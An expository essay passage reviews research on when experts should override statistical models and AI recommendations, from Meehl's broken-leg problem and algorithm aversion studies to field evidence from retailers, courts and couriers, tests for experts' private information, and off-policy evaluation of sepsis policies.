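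A broken leg is a very good reason to override a prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because it is easy to verify and its effect is obvious without statistics. Meehl doubted that psychologists often have facts this clear about their patients. A clinician may feel that a patient's tone of voice justifies overriding a prediction, but it is open to interpretation and nobody knows how strongly it predicts the outcome.

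An invented example shows how quickly mistaken overrides cancel out the benefit of correct ones. The formula predicts on 1,000 evenings that the professor will go out. On 10 of them the professor stays home with a broken leg, so the formula is wrong. It is right on 90% of the other 990, or 891 evenings.

An expert who overrides the formula only on the 10 evenings with a broken leg raises the total of correct predictions to 901. If the expert also sees a "broken leg" on 50 ordinary evenings, perhaps because the professor looked tired, the total falls to 861. The formula would have been right on 45 of those 50 evenings and wrong on five, so across all 60 overrides the expert corrects 15 errors and makes 45 new ones.

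The expert can make this mistake on no more than 12 or 13 of the 990 ordinary evenings, or about one in 80, and still break even. The limit gets stricter as the formula becomes more accurate and real exceptions become rarer. An expert who recognises every real broken leg can still do worse than the formula by exceeding this limit.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who are free to override a formula see too many exceptions, so they make more wrong changes than right ones. They thought that clinicians who overrode more sparingly might beat the formula, but said researchers had yet to test this properly. Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, where Meehl taught, omit that qualification and state that clinicians who can overrule the formula perform worse.

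Almost every case has something unusual about it, so exceptions are easy to find. One patient is older than most, another has a rare earlier illness, and a third has responded oddly to a drug. These facts are true, and an expert can usually explain why each should matter, but rarely knows how often the formula has been wrong in other cases with the same feature.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

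Research on prediction explains why overriding a model reduces accuracy, but not why people do it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey proposed an answer in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They ran five experiments in which people forecast how well business students would do or how American states would rank by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate they were, while others saw a person's, both or neither. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or on a person's, which in some experiments meant their own.

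Participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. Watching a person make larger errors did not put them off that person as much. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes.

Such a reaction would be especially damaging for a learned policy, because a patient may die even after the best available treatment. A doctor who treats such deaths as evidence of bad recommendations will blame the policy for many errors it did not make.

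Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite reaction in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one experiment, about 200 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, saw a second estimate and could then revise their own. Everyone saw the same second estimate, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. Participants also gave more weight to algorithms when forecasting the popularity of songs and judging how attractive one person would find another.

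The two sets of findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen no forecasts also tended to choose the model. People lost confidence in the model after seeing it err, and working experts have seen plenty of errors from the tools they use.

Logg and colleagues' last experiment compared 70 professionals who worked in national security for the American government and made forecasts regularly with 301 lay people recruited online. Both groups estimated a person's weight and made forecasts about business and world events. The lay people again gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals hardly changed their answers after seeing it, and their final answers were less accurate than the lay people's as a result.

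This is the most direct evidence that expertise itself can make people less accurate by leading them to ignore a model. It comes from a small group of experts in one field, and some of the questions, such as the weight estimate, had nothing to do with their work. The trade magazine Medical Economics presents the idea as well established. It reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic find algorithm aversion, that the aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians, and that adding a human check to an AI system that outperforms people makes the results worse.

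High stakes may add to the problem. In the laboratory experiment in *When it really matters* (2026), participants could use an algorithm that was recognisably better than a human expert, but they were less willing to use it when the decision was particularly important.

### Overrides in shops and courts

Companies let employees override algorithms because employees, unlike laboratory participants, have more than a little knowledge that the algorithm lacks. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested whether letting merchants override a data-driven tool was profitable at a retailer of replacement car parts. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

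Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for products whose sales had levelled off or were declining, a difference the average doesn't show. A plausible reason is that the tool has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, while the merchants may know what is about to change in the market, whereas for an old product the tool has years of data and the merchants have little to add. On these results, the retailer would have done best to allow overrides only for growing products.

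Evidence from supermarkets is less favourable to the formula. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), by Karel van Donselaar, Vishal Gaur and colleagues, covers five stores of one chain, where managers could change a system's suggestions for how much of each product to order and when. Across more than 19,000 product-store combinations, the managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

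The system was designed to keep inventory costs low and did not account for the work of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves, which the managers had to organise. Their changes looked like mistakes by the system's standard, but Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers were improving on it. They then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. The managers had noticed a factor that belonged in the formula, and adding it produced a formula that applied their idea more consistently than they had, as Dawes would have predicted.

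Courts have produced the most detailed evidence on who overrides well. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no more accurate than random ones would have been. The low-performing judges were also more inclined than the others to overreact to highly salient events, as the broken-leg argument predicts. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm and seem to have made better use of private information.

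Kentucky's legislature required judges to consult pretrial risk scores starting in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail at first but gradually returned to their earlier habits. The new practice had led to slightly more releases, but also to more missed court dates and more crime by released defendants. Whether the judges were wrong to abandon it depends on how one weighs those harms against time in jail.

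The field evidence supports a narrower claim than Bishop and Trout's. Unrestricted overriding lowered profits at the parts retailer and accuracy in most courtrooms, but each setting had a group of overrides that helped. The next section covers statistical tests for private information, which are meant to identify such groups.

### Stated dislike and actual use

Recent experiments have found only a weak link between disliking algorithms and using less of their advice, a link we would expect if dislike were why people override. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026) describes three experiments with more than 1,250 people, which Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes reported in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in 2026. Participants said whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then made an investment with real money at stake,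 received advice from one or the other at random, and could change the amount they had invested.

AI advice influenced the participants about as much as human advice did. In one experiment, those who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but they were no less influenced by the AI's recommendation. The experiments did not test whether the advice was good, so they cannot show whether the participants should have followed it more closely.

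An earlier conference poster gives more detail on how this line of research worked. Musso (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reported two experiments with 138 and 578 people, who made 32 and 26 investments each. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), the average preference in the first experiment was 57. The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no difference between the two kinds of adviser. Preference was not irrelevant, however. People with a strong preference did give more weight to advice from the source they preferred. What people said they intended to do with the advice predicted their behaviour better than which adviser they preferred. (A 2024 abstract, Musso's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports the same result for 716 people. That is the sum of the two earlier samples, so it is probably not a separate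 confirmation.)

Merkle's *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) also used real payments. In three experiments, 1,176 people received recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. As the title indicates, Merkle found appreciation of AI rather than aversion to it.

A favourable opinion of AI doesn't guarantee that its advice will influence people either. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser. But donations were about the same in all three groups, so neither adviser had a detectable effect.

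These participants were members of the public. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report, summarises the most relevant evidence on doctors, a randomised study of internal medicine faculty. The physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they believed the source was AI or human. This is evidence against a general dislike of AI among physicians, but it is weaker evidence about overrides, because doctors usually ask for a consultation when they are unsure, whereas the clinicians in the sepsis experiments often had a plan of their own.

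Other studies still find that the source of advice matters. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separated people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect" among those who must decide, which conflicts with the results of Musso and Kappes. The meta-analysis covers consumers, so it does not show how professionals respond.

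In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists judged psychological advice without knowing who had written it. They could not tell AI-written advice from expert advice, and 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. That preference could reflect strong prejudice against AI, but the researchers did not assign those beliefs, so clinicians may instead have guessed that an expert wrote whichever answer they found better.

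Experiments that assign labels at random avoid that problem, but readers may overlook the labels. In a German experiment on nutrition advice, an AI label had little effect on readers' ratings. However, Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, reports that only about 42% of those who read the labelled text noticed that it named a source at all, so we can't infer from their ratings how they feel about AI.

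Physicians sometimes follow AI too much, which a general aversion to AI would not predict. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians could consult an AI on six written cases. Although all of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI, those whose AI had errors planted in three of its suggestions scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received accurate advice. Bihorac also cites a 2023 American study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw systematically biased predictions.

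Not every study finds that experts lose accuracy by overriding. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University, reports that physicians' accuracy held steady when an AI gave them bad advice with a convincing rationale, while lay people's accuracy fell by about 21%. The results probably depend on how hard the cases were and how plausible the errors looked. A hospital that simply told its doctors to override less would increase the harm from bad advice.

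### Aversion or ordinary discounting

The term "algorithm aversion" covers two failings. A person may give an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, or less weight than they would give the same advice from a human. For example, two doctors should ideally move halfway towards a recommendation. The first moves a fifth of the way when it comes from a model and halfway when it comes from a colleague. The second moves a fifth of the way in both cases. Both doctors give the model's advice too little weight, but only the first treats algorithms differently from people.

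Psychologists knew long before AI advice became common that people generally give too much weight to their own judgement and too little to anyone else's, which researchers call egocentric discounting. Ilan Yaniv studied it in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), using only advice from people. Participants gave advice less weight the further it was from their own first opinion, and those who knew more about the subject discounted it more. Both patterns would lead experts to reject a surprising recommendation even if they had no feelings about algorithms.

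The same bias appears with artificial advisers. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes two experiments in which 89 participants dealt with seven such advisers, some more accurate than the participant and some less. Advice improved participants' performance, but less than it could have. One of the two main causes was that participants consistently gave their own judgement too much weight. One adviser was a near copy of the participant, so the experiments were about advisers' abilities and confidence rather than whether people dislike machines.

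The national security professionals studied by Logg and colleagues gave little weight to the algorithm's advice, but they gave little weight to other people's advice too. They appear to have trusted themselves more than any adviser. They did lose accuracy, but this is not evidence that experts are averse to algorithms in particular.

The content of advice can also matter more than its source. In a study reported by Dolan (2026) in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, people found health advice more credible from a nurse than from an AI, but the nature of the advice, including how intuitive it was, often mattered more than who gave it. The clinician who said "we never jump straight to vasopressors" was likewise objecting to a treatment, and might have said the same to a junior colleague.

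Confidence in one's own answer also affects how people respond to contradictory advice. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment in which Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld asked 440 people to predict how much money another player had given them, then showed them a supposed AI estimate that deliberately contradicted the prediction. Among people whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Participants became less confident after seeing the estimate, especially those who rejected it. Some of the sepsis clinicians also kept their decision but felt less sure of it. No participant received contradictory advice from a human, so the results cannot show that the effect depended on the advice seeming to come from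 AI.

Discounting advice can be reasonable when the expert knows more than the adviser, and Yaniv's better-informed participants had some grounds for relying on themselves. It becomes an error when the adviser has been more accurate in similar cases, as the formula had been for the clinicians reading personality tests.

The strongest evidence that people are especially hostile to algorithms comes from Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, where people forgave a human forecaster more readily than a model. People might favour humans in this way because they believe the algorithm is less able, or because they dislike choosing an algorithm whatever its ability. Antoniou (2025) separates these two reasons in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*. In Antoniou's preregistered experiment, people who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour those from humans.

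The remedy depends on why experts reject the advice. Evidence of a model's accuracy might persuade someone who underestimates algorithms, and letting people adjust the output might help someone who dislikes ceding control to a machine. Neither addresses an expert who would reject the same recommendation from a respected colleague because it contradicts a firm belief about the case. To tell these experts apart, researchers would have to give them the same unwelcome advice about the kind of case they handle, under human and AI labels that they notice, and then check their final decisions against a known outcome. Logg and colleagues' experiment with the national security professionals comes closest to this design, and the label made little difference in it.

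## The view that experts know things the model was never given

An expert may be right to give a model's advice little weight, because the model has only the data its developers supplied. A doctor, for example, has talked to the patient, and a courier knows which street fills with parents before school starts. Researchers have developed a test for such knowledge and have looked for it among emergency physicians, college advisers, couriers, stock managers and salespeople. They found signs of it in most of these groups, but people who have it often use it badly.

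### Missing facts, tacit knowledge and gut feelings

Experts who say they know better than a model may mean that a fact is missing from the data, that they have a skill they cannot explain, or that the case gives them a bad feeling. Discussions of overriding models often fail to distinguish these claims, although each calls for a different response.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of blood thinners, which raise the risk of severe bleeding but are left out of the standard risk score for patients who come to hospital with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The patient's electronic record may not mention them either, especially if the patient has rarely seen a doctor. An emergency physician can find out by asking, and a model could use the answer too if someone recorded it.

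Tacit knowledge is harder to supply to a model. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term for what people know but cannot fully put into words, such as how they recognise a friend's face in a crowd. The psychologist Gary Klein studied it in commanders of firefighting companies, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes that work.

Klein and two colleagues found that fire commanders usually considered only one option. The researchers had expected them to choose between two, since there was no time to compare more. With more than ten years' experience of real and imagined fires, the commanders recognised the situation and thought of a plausible response. They pictured carrying it out and acted if it seemed to work. If it had a flaw, they adjusted it or moved on to the next most plausible response. They could anticipate how flames would spread and notice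 signs that a house was about to collapse. A commander who decides this way has not compared any options, and may have little to say about why the chosen one is better than a model's.

Experts can sometimes learn to put their tacit knowledge into words. Nurses in a neonatal intensive-care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not describe how. Researchers interviewed them in detail about specific incidents and compiled a list of cues. Some of the cues had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A further study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and led to a training programme for new staff.

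A visceral reaction is a feeling about the case, such as a firefighter's dread of a building or a nurse's sense that an infant is ill. Several of the sepsis clinicians wanted to see how ill the patient looked so that they could get such a feeling. The feeling may come from tacit knowledge, when the expert has picked up real cues without being aware of them, or from a frightening case the week before.

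People who feel they know something cannot tell from the feeling whether they really do. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

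### When an intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had long studied the errors of intuition and Klein its successes, and they wrote their article to find out where they disagreed. They ended up agreeing on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that help predict what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through practice and feedback on earlier judgements.

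A burning building meets the first condition because it probably gives some warning before it collapses. The stock market does not, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. An experienced commander's hunch about a floor therefore deserves more trust than an experienced trader's hunch about a share, even if the two people feel equally sure.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked these intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. An expert whose decisions influence the outcome can see mistaken beliefs confirmed in this way for years.

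The two conditions apply to particular tasks rather than to whole professions. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did well at some tasks and badly at others.

Sepsis treatment shows how one decision can involve both kinds of task. Intensive-care doctors repeatedly see, within an hour or two, whether fluid has raised a patient's blood pressure. They can hardly learn from experience how fluid affects 90-day survival, the outcome the AI Clinician estimates, because they find out late, if at all, whether the patient survived, and many other treatments come in between. A doctor's intuition about fluids may therefore be highly skilled but concern a different outcome from the model's.

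### A test for knowledge outside the data

Alur and colleagues use an example to show why comparing experts' accuracy with an algorithm's does not reveal whether the experts know something extra. In the example, an outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus random noise. The algorithm has only X. The expert observes both X and U, but registers only whether each is above or below zero and adds the signs.

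If X is 10 and U is 2, the outcome will be about 12. The algorithm predicts 10 and the expert predicts 1 + 1 = 2, which is much less accurate. Yet among cases where X is 10, the expert's forecast tends to be higher when U is positive. The expert's poor forecasts therefore contain information that no algorithm could extract from X.

Their test looks for this kind of information directly:

1. Pair up cases that have the same values, or nearly the same, on every input the algorithm uses.
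2. Count the errors in the expert's forecasts for these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two forecasts, so that each case gets the forecast meant for the other. The outcomes stay where they are.
4. Count the errors again, and repeat the coin tosses many times.
5. Work out how often the swapped forecasts do as well as the real ones.

If an expert relies only on the algorithm's inputs, any difference between their forecasts for two cases with identical inputs is random, so swapping the forecasts should not add errors on average. If swapping nearly always adds errors, the expert must have used information outside the inputs to tell the cases apart.

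Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for eight characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It also uses the patient's sex, but only to decide how many points a haemoglobin level earns. The researchers treated the physician's decision to admit a patient as a forecast of an adverse outcome, meaning that the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

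By the usual measures, the physicians did no better than the score. They admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome. Their decisions were right for 55% of the patients, while a rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right for 60%. The physicians admitted 99% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, and the rule would have admitted 98%.

The smallest run of the swap test used 100 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine inputs. In 94 pairs, a swap did not change the number of errors, because the physicians had made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome. In the other six, the physicians had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had an adverse outcome. They had admitted the patient with the adverse outcome in five of these six pairs.

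Six coin tosses have 64 equally likely outcomes. One gets all six pairs right, beating the physicians, and six get exactly five right, tying with them. The test counts half of the ties, so chance would match the physicians in (1 + 3) / 64, or 6.25%, of the reshuffles. Alur and colleagues ran 1,000 random reshuffles and got 6.1%, which is suggestive but just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. The evidence became very strong with more pairs, although the two patients were not quite identical in 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the largest run.

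| Pairs compared | Right patient admitted | Wrong patient admitted | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.1% |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.1% |

The physicians knew something relevant that was not among the nine inputs, so no algorithm restricted to those inputs could fully replace them. A model with access to the whole medical record might still replace them. The test does not show whether the physicians were using a missing fact, such as the patient's use of blood thinners, or an impression of how the patient looked.

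The same test would be hard to run on a policy like the AI Clinician, which uses 48 variables, because hardly any two patients match on all of them. Researchers would have to pair patients who are merely similar, and the doctors might then be responding to a recorded difference that the model could also use. A more serious problem is that the test treats decisions as forecasts. This was reasonable in the bleeding study, because a different specialist usually decided later whether a patient needed an urgent procedure. In sepsis, the dose itself affects whether the patient survives, and Alur and colleagues say that their method does not allow for decisions that change the outcome.

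### Advisers and couriers

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to such decisions. It used data from a randomised trial of intensive advising at Georgia State University, in which software flagged at-risk students and specially trained advisers decided how to help them. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with students and recorded which of 20 interventions they had used, such as correcting a student's schedule or sending the student to an instructor.

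For five of the interventions, the advisers' choices correlated with students' later grades or persistence in a way that the data available to an algorithm could not explain. Schechtman and colleagues estimate from this that advisers "plausibly" targeted two out of three interventions using knowledge the algorithm lacked. The advisers' notes support this, since they mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans.

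The word "plausibly" is needed because an intervention can pass the test without doing any good. An adviser who senses that a student is in trouble may recommend tutoring, and the student may then get poor grades whether or not the tutoring helps. The recommendation would still be related to the grades, because the adviser sensed the trouble. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational records alone cannot establish that an action was both well targeted and effective. The advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7%, but the trial compared the whole programme with ordinary advising, so the advisers' discretion may have contributed little to the gain. None of the other ten institutions in the trial found a significant benefit.

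Couriers seem likely to have information a model lacks, since they drive the same streets every day. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, examined about 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai. They trained a model to predict travel times, computed the fastest order of stops for each of 54,390 routes, and compared it with the order the courier chose. The courier's next stop matched the computed one 47% of the time. By the model's predictions, the median route took 54% longer than it needed to.

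The 54% is not evidence that couriers lack local knowledge, because the computed route is the one with the shortest predicted time, so almost any other route must have a longer one. Comparing couriers' actual times with the predicted times for their own routes is a better test. Couriers who were avoiding traffic jams that the model had missed should have beaten those predictions, but the median route took 51% longer than predicted, and couriers who strayed further from the computed route did not beat the predictions any more often.

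The couriers tended to drive to the nearest stop even when this made the rest of the route longer, especially in the evening rush hour and when they had many parcels left. More experienced couriers gave distance a little less weight. Favoring the nearest stop looks more like a shortcut for a hard problem than like expertise. But the data do not show whether a courier went out of the way to reach an office before it closed, and Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul do not know what route advice, if any, the couriers received.

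Their finding also complicates a popular way of learning from drivers. In *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, Dieter, Caron and Schryen cite a study of a soft-drinks company whose drivers departed from the planned tour in three out of four deliveries. They propose training a model on the tours that drivers actually took and keeping planned tours close to its predictions. They explicitly assume that a pattern many drivers share probably reflects knowledge of traffic and parking, because preferences differ from driver to driver. However, the Shanghai couriers shared a strong preference for nearby stops, and it appears to have slowed them down.

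### Stock managers and salespeople

In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker and colleagues describe a car parts retailer whose managers could override a model's recommendations about which parts each shop should stock. In the product category they studied, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the model when they probably should not have, so only about one override in five was justified. In another 10% of decisions, they accepted a recommendation they could have improved.

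The managers did better when the model had little useful data. They were more likely to override it for new parts and for parts with volatile demand, and their overrides improved decisions in both groups. This agrees with the earlier finding that merchants' overrides helped only for products whose sales were still growing. Overrides made decisions worse when managers were under pressure from independent shop owners, who wanted to tie up less cash in stock.

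The finding about volatile products may not hold elsewhere. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a field experiment with about 1,888 retail products. Human input improved forecasts most when uncertainty was low and the forecast horizon was long, and it helped least when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short. "Uncertainty" can mean that the model lacks data a manager could get from a supplier or customer, as with a new part. It can also mean that demand is erratic and nobody has a valid cue, so Kahneman and Klein's first condition fails and the manager has nothing to add.

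The best evidence on salespeople comes from an American company that sells aluminium to industrial customers. The company has no price list, so its salespeople set a price for every order, often after talking to the customer. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a model of each of the 17 salespeople from that person's past prices. Like Dawes's models of the judges who predicted students' grades, each model contained only the salesperson's own expertise, applied consistently.

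For eight working days, salespeople entered a price for each order, and the system then chose at random whether to show them their model's price. They could accept it, keep their own or enter a new one. Profit per item was about 11% higher with the recommendation ($105.11) than without it ($94.16). Most of the gain came from customers accepting more of the quotes.

The salespeople moved towards the recommended price in only 19% of cases, compared with 14% when they hadn't seen it. One, who felt they had already considered everything, said, "I am not likely to follow the recommended price". Many thought the tool might help their colleagues but that their own customers were different. They followed its recommendations less after a day when many customers had accepted their quotes, which suggests that overconfidence was part of the reason.

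The salespeople probably also had private information. Customers were more likely to accept a quote when a salesperson had seen the model's price and deliberately moved the quote in the opposite direction than when a salesperson without a recommendation made the same kind of change. This is weak evidence at most, because there were only about 100 such cases and the salespeople had picked them. A simulation on 11,621 other orders estimated that profit would have been 4.9% higher if the models had set every price, even without what the salespeople had learned on the phone. On average, the salespeople's inconsistency had therefore lost the company more money than their private information had earned.

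### Having information and using it well

Experts may have valuable knowledge and still lose accuracy by overriding, and the way people combine their own view with a model's helps to explain why. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that most people simply average the two:

final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

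The problem is that the weight w stays about the same whether or not the person has private information. Doctors in the simulated hospital room likewise moved about as far towards unsafe advice as towards safe advice. In an invented example, a manager forecasts sales of two products. The algorithm forecasts 100 for each, which is accurate under ordinary conditions. The manager's own estimate of ordinary sales is too low, at 80, but the manager also knows that a local festival will add 40 sales of the first product.

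| | Product with a festival | Ordinary product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 120 | 80 |
| Average of the two | 110 | 90 |
| Algorithm's forecast plus the festival | 140 | 100 |
| Actual sales | 140 | 100 |

Averaging the manager's forecast with the algorithm's gives too little weight to the manager's knowledge of the festival and too much to the manager's poor sense of ordinary sales. No other fixed weight solves both problems, because giving the manager's forecast more weight reduces the first and worsens the second. The manager should start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it only for the festival.

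Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people in an online experiment to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's, using a constant weight, and this raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, participants learned which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them. Their error fell by 25%, presumably because they could tell which of their own facts the algorithm had already included. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, which reduced error by 34%.

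Radiologists make a related mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the summary of a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. Suppose a shadow on a scan raises the odds of disease from even to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The radiologist and the AI each arrive at 75% from the same shadow. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will triple the odds again, to 9 to 1, and report 90%, although there is no new evidence.

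This error has the opposite effect from discounting the AI, and a radiologist may make both errors. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, because of such errors, a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the same combination of private information and imperfect weighing. In the model, AI assistance can improve or worsen decisions.

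In a later study of fact-checking, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information, rather than because they underestimated the AI. Assurances about a model's quality will do little for an expert who makes this mistake and needs to find out how often their own hunches have been right.

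### Which knowledge could become a model input

Missing facts are the easiest to supply. If blood thinners matter, the hospital can add a question about them to its form. Because past records lack the answers, the model cannot use them until there are enough new cases to learn their effect. A treatment policy needs enough cases of each treatment with and without the new fact. Some facts, such as the professor's broken leg, are so rare that they will never reach that number, and for these an override is the only practical remedy.

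Tacit knowledge can become a model input once somebody puts it into words. After the interviews with the neonatal nurses, a nurse could in principle tick off each cue on a chart. When nobody can describe the knowledge, developers can train a model to imitate the experts' decisions, as Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer did. Imitation makes the experts' judgement more consistent, but it also reproduces their systematic mistakes. For example, a model trained on the Shanghai couriers' decisions would learn to head for the nearest stop.

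Experts can also adjust an algorithm's inputs and leave the calculation to the algorithm. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where merchants could change the sales forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. Profit rose by an average of 4.92% compared with full automation. In the earlier experiment with car-parts merchants, overriding the tool had lowered profits. The experiments may have differed in other ways, but the contrast makes sense because a merchant may know that a part is about to sell well without being good at working out how many to keep in each shop.

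The same approach could work for visceral reactions. A nurse could rate how ill a patient looks from 1 to 5, and the model could learn from later outcomes how much the rating adds to the recorded measurements. Some of the formulas Meehl reviewed in 1954 already used staff impressions this way. The nurse would have to rate the patient before seeing the model's recommendation, or the rating might partly repeat it. The hospital could then find out which nurses' sense of alarm predicts outcomes, something the nurses can't tell from how strong the feeling is.

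Some of what experts know can't be recorded, but an organisation may still be able to predict when it will be useful. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer trained a second model to assign each order to either a salesperson or that person's pricing model, using only recorded facts about the order and the customer. It assigned 32% of the orders to the salespeople, mostly orders with several items or with unusual weights or costs. In the simulation, this division raised profit by 7.8% over the salespeople's own prices, compared with 4.9% for full automation. The salespeople may have done better on unusual orders because they knew more about them, or only because a simple pricing model handles such orders badly, but the company could profit from the division without knowing which explanation was right.

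## The view that the objection may show the policy is wrong

An expert who has no private information may still be right to override a policy, because the policy may be bad. Developers usually test a learned policy on records of other people's decisions, and a harmful policy can score very well on such a test. An expert finding a recommendation absurd is sometimes the first sign of trouble.

### Testing a policy on other people's decisions

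The most direct test of a treatment policy is to use it on some patients and compare them with others. Hospitals are reluctant to do this without evidence that the policy is safe, so researchers start with off-policy evaluation, using existing records. A common method is importance sampling, which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain with sepsis as their example. It counts the patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends and ignores or discounts the rest:

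estimated value = (1/N) × Σ wₙ × Rₙ

wₙ = the product, over all steps t, of π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

N is the number of patients and Rₙ is the total reward for patient n, such as +100 for survival and −100 for death. The weight wₙ compares two probabilities at each step. The numerator, π, is the probability that the policy would choose the action the doctor took, and the denominator, b, is the probability that doctors choose that action for patients in the same state. If the policy always recommends a single action, π is 1 when the doctor took that action and 0 otherwise, so one mismatch anywhere in a patient's record makes the whole weight zero.

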